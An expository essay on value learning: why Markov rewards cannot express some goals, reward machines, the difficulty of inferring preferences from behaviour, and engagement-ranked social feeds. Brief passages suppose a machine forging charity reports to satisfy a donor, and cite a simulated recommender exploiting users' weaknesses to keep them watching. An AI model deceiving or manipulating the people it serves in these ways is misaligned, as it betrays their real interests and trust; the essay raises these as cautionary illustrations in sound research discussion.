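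A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function R(s, a). Under the Markov assumption, the reward and the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A course of behaviour then scores

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

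The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

### Two Fridays and one Saturday

On Friday, Nora's neighbour asks her to help him move house the next day, and she says yes or no. By Saturday he has forgotten the conversation, so nothing that happens next depends on her answer. Whichever answer she gave, the recorded state is that Nora is at home with a free day and her neighbour is loading a van. She thinks she should help if she promised to, but otherwise she would rather rest.

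For a Markov reward to favour helping after a yes, it must satisfy

R(yes) + γR(help) > R(yes) + γR(rest)

so R(help) must be greater than R(rest). To favour resting after a no, R(rest) must be greater than R(help). No two numbers can do both. A bonus for saying yes on Friday would not help, because Nora would collect it whether or not she kept her word.

Adding one bit to the state to record whether she promised solves the problem. There are then two Saturday states instead of one, and the reward can be 1 for helping in the state with a promise, 1 for resting in the state without one, and 0 otherwise. This is like recording whether an apple is the last one, except that the missing fact is about the past.

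A designer could easily overlook this bit, because the original state predicts what the neighbour does next just as well without it. The promise matters only for judging what Nora does.

Suppose a machine without the bit observes 100 such Saturdays. Nora helps on the 20 that follow a promise and rests on the other 80. A Boltzmann choice model with β = 1, fitted to these choices, gives resting a utility about 1.4 higher than helping (the natural logarithm of 80/20) and treats every kept promise as a mistake.

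### Which tasks a reward can express

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues examined what this requires when the reward is Markov in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who learns from whatever reward she gives him.

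Alice's task can take three forms. She may have a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. She may rank policies from better to worse, leaving some unranked. Or she may rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For example, she might want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a nearer target within twenty.

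Abel and colleagues prove that, for each form, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. In another, with two states and two actions, Bob must take a different action in each state.

Nora's case has the same structure as this last task. The acceptable policies are to say yes and help, or to say no and rest. The unacceptable ones are to say yes and rest, or to say no and help. The values of the acceptable pair sum to R(yes) + R(no) + γR(help) + γR(rest), and so do the values of the unacceptable pair. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

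A reward can still make any single policy the best. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, does this by giving +1 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action. Alice could use such a reward to make Bob say yes and then help. But under that reward he would also help if he had said no, and he would never be free to decline. He would keep his promises, but the reward would not distinguish keeping a promise from doing an unpromised favour.

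Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists. It works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. The weight on each state and action is the average number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later occurrences discounted. Each requirement that one policy have a higher value than another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If that margin is not positive, no reward expresses the task. For Nora, γR(help) would have to be both greater and less than γR(rest) by the margin, so the margin cannot be positive.

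When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them only with unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because a series of single-state improvements leads from any policy to the best one, and a series that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through one of these neighbours before it reaches the acceptable set.

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The result suggests that the failures are not confined to contrived examples, although random sets are not a sample of human values.

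### Preferences over whole histories

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over histories, which are whole sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, some utility function u represents them. The reward at each step t can then be defined as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history h so far.

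r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Suppose Nora assigns a utility of 1 to keeping a promise and to resting when she made none, and 0 to the other two histories and to Friday's answer on its own. Helping then earns 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. Without discounting, the rewards along any history add up to its utility, apart from a constant, so maximising them gives her what she prefers. But the agent may have to remember the whole history to work out its next reward.

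For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two possible futures, A and B, must multiply the difference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

An earlier step can shrink or remove the difference, but never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent preferences over histories if and only if those preferences meet all five conditions. Nora's preferences violate the fifth. If she said yes on Friday, she prefers helping to resting, and if she said no, she prefers resting. Whichever she would otherwise prefer, one of those answers must reverse it.

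Promise-keeping is still a preference here. Nora ranks the four histories completely and consistently, and her ranking can meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The failure comes from trying to write that ranking as a sum of rewards on states that omit the promise. This is a good reason to distrust a particular reward function, but not to think that no preference ordering could represent what she cares about. Decision theorists also study such preferences. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, defines a ranking of plans for each possible history.

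Some concerns fall outside preferences over histories. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so they must count as equally good in Bowling and colleagues' framework. Similarly, a man might want to be someone who would make great sacrifices to keep a promise, even if nobody ever asks him to. His behavior in the situations he actually faces may not show whether he is that person.

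### Goals that need more than memory

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three more kinds of goal. It requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because learning systems in complex environments usually find only imperfect policies.

Multi-objective tasks combine several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace those rewards only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. Suppose Nora has ten hours to give to two neighbours and wants the one who gets less to get as much as possible. She prefers five hours each to ten for one. With weights *v* and *w* on the neighbours' hours, 5*v* + 5*w* would have to exceed both 10*v* and 10*w*, which is impossible because it is their average. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward also cannot express goals with minimum thresholds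 or strict priorities.

Memory helps with only some of these goals. If Nora cares how many hours each neighbour actually receives, a running tally in the state is enough. If she cares about the hours each can expect, she will prefer drawing lots among all ten to picking someone herself, even though she has no preference about whom to pick. That preference violates independence, so no utility function over the hours they receive can represent it. A strict priority, such as safety first and speed only to break ties, violates continuity. It is still a preference ordering, but representing it takes a list of numbers, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) studies as an alternative to a single reward. Ines's unranked careers are another exception, because the reward hypothesis rules out incomparable goals, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

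In a risk-sensitive task, a cautious person might prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent this caution with a utility function that flattens as the total grows. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can represent it across all possible trajectories when γ is at least 0.5. Any two such rewards that rank the trajectories alike give totals that differ only in scale and starting point, so neither total can be a flattened version of the other. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much someone has already won, so the state would also need to record past winnings.

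Skalse and Abate describe "modal tasks", which depend on what an agent could do. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be *able* to return to where it started, even if it never does. In any one environment, a designer could list the states with no way back and penalise them. That list would be wrong in an environment with different exits, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what the agent could do. Many people have values like this. A woman who never plans to leave her town may still object if someone closes the only road out. Her daily life could look the same with the road open or closed, and her choices would reveal the value only if she had a chance to do something about the road.

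### Reward machines and temporal logic

When the trouble is a missing memory, a reward machine can supply it. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a device with a fixed number of internal states that change when certain events occur. The reward depends on the internal state as well as the latest event. Nora's machine needs two:

| Internal state | Event | Reward | Next internal state |
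|---|---|---|---|
| **No promise** | Nora says yes | 0 | Promise |
| **No promise** | Nora says no | 0 | No promise |
| **No promise** | She rests | 1 | No promise |
| **No promise** | She helps | 0 | No promise |
| **Promise** | She helps | 1 | No promise |
| **Promise** | She rests | 0 | No promise |

If the learner treats the reward machine's internal state as part of the world's state, the reward is Markov again. Standard learning algorithms then work as usual, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) uses an earlier version of this idea, labelling each state with enough history to determine the reward. A reward machine can follow sequences, loops and conditions, but because its number of internal states is fixed, it cannot keep an exact count of favours owed if that count may grow without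 limit.

Linear temporal logic expresses goals as formulas about time, using words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Nora's rule about promises might read "always, if she promises, then eventually she helps". However many weeks pass without help, she might still help later, so no finite record can show that she has broken the rule. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a standard guarantee of learning a nearly optimal policy from finitely many interactions is possible only for formulas that can be settled in a fixed number of steps, such as "she helps by Saturday".

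*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives one ordering of policies that temporal logic and reward machines can produce but Markov rewards cannot, and another that Markov rewards can produce but temporal logic cannot. Temporal logic is therefore not simply a richer version of Markov reward. Linear temporal logic also cannot express the wish to keep the road open, because its formulas describe only what actually happens.

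### What a richer language costs

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare eleven such languages by what they can express and which computations they make easy. For value learning, another criterion is how well a person's choices identify her goal within the language.

As a class of reward functions grows, the number of functions that fit her choices never falls and usually rises. For example, a log that holds one yes-or-no fact about each of the last ten days can take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, forms. If the reward can depend on the log in any way, the learner has to compare helping with resting separately for each form, and 100 Saturdays can cover at most 100 of those comparisons. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for concentrating on Markov rewards.

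The Markov learner has only one comparison to make, and its estimate of 1.4 was precise but wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that most reward-learning algorithms fit a single Markov reward, and that many goals cannot be expressed as one. The best compromise is probably a small memory that records the right things, although someone has to decide what those are.

Suppose that in every week when Nora promised to help, her neighbour had also lent her his ladder. A reward machine that tracks promises and one that tracks favours would fit her behaviour equally well, just as loyalty and thrift both fitted the receipts from the corner shop. If the designer provided a bit only for promises, the answer would be definite, but only because the designer had ruled out favours in advance.

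Researchers have begun to study how much behaviour can reveal about a reward machine. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) tackles the case where the learner sees neither the rewards nor the machine's internal states. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), the learner must also work out which events matter. It is given a model of the environment, a limit on the number of internal states and the optimal behaviour for histories up to some length. Both papers start from optimal behaviour, which no real person supplies. Even with optimal behaviour, the goal of the 2026 work is only to find a machine that produces the same policy as the true one. If loans and promises always came together in Nora's street, the favour-tracking machine would meet that goal, but it would give the wrong advice the first time she made a promise to someone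 who had never lent her anything.

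## One pattern of behaviour with opposite values behind it

The methods for inferring reward machines assume that the observed behaviour is optimal. An observer who doesn't know how well someone's actions serve their goals can't be sure even whether that person likes or dislikes what they choose. Suppose Leo always picks chocolate over spinach. At least three explanations predict this choice. He may like chocolate and be good at getting what he likes. He may hate it and be so bad at getting what he likes that he ends up with chocolate every time. Or he may have no feelings about either food and pick chocolate mechanically.

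Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nothing in Leo's behaviour rules out the second account, even though nobody would believe it of a real person.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and assigns each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. Together they produce the person's policy, π:

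p(R) = π

The observer has to work backwards from the policy to the planner and the reward. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. They call a planner-reward pair (p, R) compatible if it produces that policy.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems because they show that no method can succeed without assumptions.

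A machine that guesses wrongly about someone's reward can have high regret, which is the gap between the reward its policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a machine does, some reward function would give it at least half of the greatest possible regret. Suppose Leo's reward is 1 for one food and −1 for the other, and a machine has to feed him without knowing which is which. If it serves the wrong food, its regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, it earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1, and no other strategy guarantees less.

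Armstrong and Mindermann present the theorem as a case of David Hume's principle that claims about what ought to be never follow from claims about what is. This is a little misleading, because whether Leo likes chocolate is an ordinary fact about him. The theorem shows that this fact doesn't follow from his behaviour alone, but it might still follow from his behaviour together with other facts, such as how his brain works.

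### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists also have data that fit countless theories, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. They then describe three absurd pairs that are close to the simplest possible:

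| Planner | Reward | What this implies about Leo |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the reward and follows Leo's policy** | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| **Takes the action with the highest immediate reward** | 1 for whatever Leo's policy does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does, and never makes a mistake |
| **Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward** | −1 for whatever Leo's policy does, 0 for anything else | He wants to avoid everything he does, and always fails |

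These pairs are simple because each can be built from the shortest program for any compatible pair. Applying that program's planner to its reward gives Leo's policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any row of the table. If the shortest program is a million bits long and the extra lines add 200, no absurd pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits.

The same method gives every pair of planner and reward an opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward and change the planner so that it treats every reward as its negative, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer. If Leo's choices come from loving chocolate and being good at getting what he loves, we can explain them almost as simply by saying that he hates chocolate and is good at getting what he hates.

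"Slightly longer" depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the right account of Leo could be the single digit 0 and every other account could be enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the steps of their proof, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, add at most a few bits. They acknowledge that nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language.

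A common way to apply Occam's razor is to halve an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit needed to write it. If the two reversals add just ten bits, Leo's hatred of chocolate starts out 1,024 times less probable than his love of it. No later evidence could change that ratio, because both accounts predict the same behaviour. But the ratio would depend on using a language in which "maximise" is easier to write than "minimise". A language with the opposite bias could make his hatred of chocolate more probable.

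Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account of a person most of us would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account has to specify how strong this bias is in each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's lotteries, the respondents disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

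Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs might not rule out the planner in the table's second row. That planner seems to have to run Leo's policy once for every possible action, but if it can read the reward function's code, it could extract the policy and run it just once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex also leaves a gap, because an absurd account could meet that requirement by using the table's first row for half of all situations and the second row for the rest.

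### Whether the argument would also rule out physics

One critic of the conjecture argues that it proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws, much as Armstrong and Mindermann combine a reward with a planner. Absurd combinations are possible in physics too, such as an empty void at the start and laws that list everything that happened next. Physicists still rely on simplicity to find the real laws. The critic adds that a reasonable account of Leo could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate his behaviour. Each absurd account would then consist of the reasonable one plus some extra code, and Occam's razor would reject it.

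This is a good objection to the conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support only with informal arguments. But the critic shows only that the reasonable account might be the simplest, and even he doubts that it is. Nobody built Leo out of a planner and a reward, so the shortest program for his behaviour may well be a model of a brain with many interacting parts. Someone would still have to decide which parts express his values and which produce his mistakes.

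Armstrong shows in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* how hard it can be to infer values from behaviour, even for a tiny program. An agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. Even someone who reads the whole program can interpret the switch in three ways: it may override the agent's love of the first button, as brain surgery might, free the agent from an obligation that kept it away from the second, or change which button the agent enjoys.

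Value learning also differs from physics because the choice between theories with identical predictions has practical consequences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories of gravity with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. Two accounts of Leo could agree about everything he would ever do, yet a machine acting on one would serve him chocolate and a machine acting on the other would serve him spinach.

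### Cheap assumptions

Other critics accept that a learner needs an extra assumption but think obvious ones will do. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of picking up a knife that morning and making a sandwich, when self-injury was just as possible. The commenter thought this one example was enough to rule out any account on which people want the reverse of what they do. Others suggested assuming that people are much better than chance at getting what they want, or that the reward function alone predicts much of their behaviour.

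Armstrong agrees that such rules eliminate the absurd pairs, but he doubts that this is enough, because a vast number of other wrong reward functions remain. He thinks ruling them all out would take as much information as writing down the right one.

The critics are right that the assumption is simple. "People usually get what they want" is enough to establish that Leo likes chocolate, but it is much less useful for details. If Leo eats five bars in an evening, we can't use it to tell whether the fifth was a pleasure or a lapse. It is also an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and it could be false. One commenter asks what would happen if people's actions, for reasons nobody yet understands, were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A machine that assumed people do better than chance would infer that they wanted that future.

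### Modelling the mistakes

In resource-rational models, apparent mistakes result from making the best use of limited time and attention. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) discusses one such model by Matějka and McKay, in which a person first decides how much to find out about the options. With a suitable penalty for gathering information, the best strategy produces Boltzmann choice probabilities. On this interpretation, the woman who chose coffee on 27 mornings out of 100 did so because she didn't think it was worth the effort to work out which drink she would enjoy more, not because she slipped or her tastes changed.

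Such a model has to assume how unpleasant thinking is for a person, and that assumption determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose a man could expect to save $100 by spending an hour comparing phone plans, but doesn't. He made a mistake if the hour would be as unpleasant to him as losing $20, but not if it would be as unpleasant as losing $120. His behaviour is consistent with either. A more ambitious version explains biases as good strategies for the environments in which people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

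Another approach is to learn people's biases from tasks where the researcher already knows the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes several examples. Some researchers used such tasks to estimate how randomly people choose, or what those people believe about how the task works. Others assumed that drivers don't want to hit obstacles, and used this to estimate how skilled the drivers were. A learner can then use these estimates to interpret behaviour in tasks where it doesn't know the reward.

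This is probably the most practical of the replies, but it still needs an assumption about mistakes. Someone has to decide that drivers who hit obstacles do so by mistake, not because they want to. The learner must also assume that people make the same kinds of errors outside the laboratory. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare such judgments to the labels people attach to training data. Their examples include "a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry, and this is bad" and "moral values matter more than tastes". They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

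A machine that learns about people's biases can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that chose one video a day for each of 150 users. When it knew both their preferences and their weaknesses, and aimed only to keep them watching, they finished about 77% of the videos but would have been better off doing something else. When it chose the videos that best suited their preferences, they finished only about 46% but benefited from watching. The simulation illustrates the danger but can't measure it, because Gorman and Armstrong assumed that tricks such as cliffhangers keep people watching without adding to their enjoyment.

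People seem to interpret each other well enough without any of these methods. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and what counts as sensible behaviour. These assumptions serve the same purpose as the principle of charity in Lewis's account of Karl.

### What remains uncertain when the planner is known

Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder ambiguity even when the observer knows exactly how the person turns rewards into actions. In the Boltzmann model, choices reveal only the differences between the long-run values of actions, as they did with tea and coffee. Now let h be any function that gives each state a number, and let s′ be the state that follows s. The reward function

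r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r. In effect, the person collects a bonus for reaching a state and pays it back on leaving, so the bonuses cancel out. For a closely related model, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that every reward function that produces the same behaviour has this form. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general environments, with a further exception for rewards attached to things that never happen.

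For example, Priya takes a bus to the station and then a train to her office. One reward function gives her 10 for reaching the office. Another also gives her 4 for boarding the bus and takes away 4 when she leaves the station. Without discounting, her journey is worth 10 under both. If the council reroutes the bus straight to her office, the journey is worth 14 under the second function, because she still gets the 4 for boarding but no longer passes through the station, where she would lose it. A machine that had learned this second function would put her on the bus on mornings when she would rather walk.

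Economists often deal with this by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, such as zero for staying at home. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed choices perfectly but fail when circumstances change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with rewards that can vary over time, and narrows the possibilities with other assumptions, such as that the rewards rarely change. For rewards that depend only on the state, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives a condition on the environment under which behaviour determines them up to a constant.

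Observing someone in new situations can also resolve this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that seeing someone act in two sufficiently different environments reveals their reward function except for a constant. Watching Priya before and after the bus changed route might be enough to identify hers. More environments would not help with Leo, because the reversed planner with the reversed reward produces the same behaviour as the original pair in all of them.

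### Petrol and gin

These results also assume that the observer knows what the person believes. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin. It actually contains petrol, which he is about to mix with tonic and drink. An observer who assumed the man knew what was in the bottle would conclude that he liked petrol.

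Hausman uses this kind of mistake to argue that preferences cannot be choices. His example is Romeo, who kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead. Romeo would much rather elope with her, and he could, since she is alive, but his choice doesn't reveal that preference. On Thoma's approach, the man in Williams's story chose what he took to be gin, but an observer can say so only after finding out what he believed.

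False beliefs can even lead someone with the opposite value to behave the same way. De Font-Reaulx's Miriam gets a flu vaccination that is worth 15 to her, because she rates having the flu at −100 and thinks the vaccine lowers her risk by 15 percentage points. The vaccination would also be worth 15 if she rated the flu at −300 and thought the vaccine lowered her risk by 5 points, or if she wanted to catch the flu, rated it at +100, and thought the vaccine *raised* her risk by 15 points.

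Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has four tens. Her reasoning is sound in both cases, but the two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer could learn more by seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Reading the steps of her reasoning would also help, but only if the observer could tell what each step referred to.

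In a model with ten states and three actions, knowing all of someone's choice probabilities provides only 20 independent numbers, but by Rawat and Rust's count, the person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor contain 321 unknowns. Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Under that assumption, the man in Williams's story would appear to want to drink petrol. Others assume they know the reward and solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis in which researchers assume that servers want to win and infer how they think the direction of a serve affects their chances.

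*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) confirms that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world. It considers the range of actions an agent might take in a new situation, given all the models that fit its past behaviour, rather than trying to find the one true model. This is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but a machine serving someone a drink must still choose which drink to serve.

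Beliefs are at least easier to test than planners. Someone can tell the man that the bottle contains petrol and see whether he puts it down. If he does, he probably wanted gin. This still requires the modest assumption that people usually try to get what they want, since a man who always acted against his own wants would put the bottle down because he wanted petrol.

### Valuing things that nobody will check

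Telling someone the truth is a good test when the truth is available, but people also care about things they will never observe. In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth called this difficulty the pointers problem, after the computing term for data that records where something else is stored. He argued that people's values depend on variables in their own models of the world, not on what they see. A machine therefore has to work out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in reality.

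Suppose Rosa pays $20 a month to protect whales in an ocean she will never visit, and the charity sends her reports on how they are doing. She wants the whales to be alive, and the reports are only her evidence that they are. If the reports have always been accurate, her payments are equally consistent with caring about whales and with enjoying good news about them. A machine that treated the reports as what she valued could satisfy her by forging them. She would never find out, so nothing she did afterwards would correct the machine's mistake.

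Her choices could reveal the difference if she had the chance to pay for an independent count of the whales. Someone who only wanted good news would have no reason to pay for a count that might bring bad news. But a machine could draw the right conclusion only if its model represented the whales separately from the reports, just as Nora's machine had to represent her promise separately from the van outside.

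The machine may also find that a person's concept doesn't match anything in its own model. An eighteenth-century collector of jade could not have said whether he valued jadeite or nephrite, because nobody yet knew that "jade" covered two different minerals. A concept may also refer to nothing. A widow might leave food out every night for her husband's ghost. If there are no ghosts, the machine cannot make his ghost content. It could help her prepare the food, or look for something real that she would accept instead, such as other people remembering him. She has made all her choices so far believing he was there, so they don't show what she would want if she stopped believing it.

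## A social media feed and wants that people disown

Hana opens a social media app at eleven to check one message, scrolls until midnight, and wishes she had gone to sleep. She has no false belief to correct, unlike the widow who feeds a ghost, who might want something else if she learned the truth. Hana knew how late it was and roughly what the posts would be like, and she has had the same regret many times before. Her hour of scrolling still gives the company that runs the app evidence that she wanted more posts.

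Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement use engagement as evidence of what people want. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, described this as optimising for revealed preferences and tested whether it also gives people what they say they want.

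### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension covered each user's screen while it collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, to represent a chronological feed. Each user then saw all the tweets in random order, rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like that one. The chronological feed already reflects whom people choose to follow, so comparing the two feeds shows what the algorithm adds to that choice.

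The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices, by 0.17 standard deviations.

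Users still rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (0.06), so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. The exception was politics, where they rated the algorithm's choices lower (0.18). Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of about 20. These tweets expressed more happiness and less anger than those the algorithm chose. They were also less partisan, but mainly because users had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A stated preference may be no more endorsed than a click, since someone could ask to see every insult aimed at her opponents and be ashamed of it a year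 later.

The simulation drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of them picked by the algorithm, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards opponents fell too, and the share of tweets from the user's own side did not rise. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at only one point in time.

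A later experiment, reported in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, changed what people saw for six months. During the 2024 American presidential election, researchers randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit to a control group or one of five alternative rankings. According to Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible*, one ranking added news from ideologically varied sources, and another replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The researchers report that the new rankings reduced polarisation.

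*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) found that the alternative rankings, taken together, reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. The increase suggests that X's existing ranking was not the most engaging one available, since any change to a feed already tuned to hold people as long as possible should shorten their visits. But longer visits to a less divisive feed don't show that people endorse the extra time.

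### When longer sessions mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may love chips, or may hope the host will move it out of reach. If the guest wants it moved, a host who refills it out of kindness could make things worse.

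Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each post, the impulsive part takes her straight to the next one with probability *p*, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of *v* from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it still wants more with probability *q*. Viewing each post also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The reflective part also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive part is likely to keep her there.

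A session then has two stages. In the first, she benefits from an average of 1/(1 − *q*) posts. In the second, she has had enough but the impulsive part keeps her for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more. If she opens the app, the averages are:

Posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. Hana benefits from five posts on average and gains 2 from each, so without the impulsive part her benefit would be 10. Making the posts more moreish has the following effect:

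| Moreishness (*p*) | Average posts per session | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5 | 10 |
| **0.5** | 6 | 9 |
| **0.8** | 9 | 6 |
| **0.9** | 14 | 1 |
| **0.92** | 0, because she stops opening the app | 0 |

A company that raised *p* and tracked only the length of her sessions would see them grow steadily longer until she suddenly quit. The most engaging value of *p* is 10/11, where she reads 15 posts and her benefit is zero.

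The company can't solve this by always distrusting long sessions. If *p* were 0 and *q* were 8/9, Hana would also read nine posts on average, but her benefit would be 18 instead of 6. Moreishness isn't always harmful either. Suppose posts get somewhat better as they get more moreish, so that *v* is 3 + *p*. As *p* rises from 0 to 0.5, her benefit increases from 10 to 11.5. By the time *p* reaches 0.9, her benefit has fallen to 5.5, even though her sessions have kept getting longer.

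Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, there are two possible reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the reflective part's interest for longer while providing less value per item. A long series of tutorials can have the second effect when one short video would have answered the question.

The company in this model wants to benefit its users and goes wrong only because it misinterprets their behaviour, so removing the profit motive would not be enough. But the model counts only what benefits the reflective part of the user, a perspective that Kleinberg and colleagues adopt without trying to prove it. Another observer could say that Hana has two sets of wants and that both are hers.

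### Wanting not to want

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a reason to side with one want over another. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as Hana's desire to keep scrolling. A second-order desire is about one's own desires. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a certain desire to be the one she acts on. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to act on it. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

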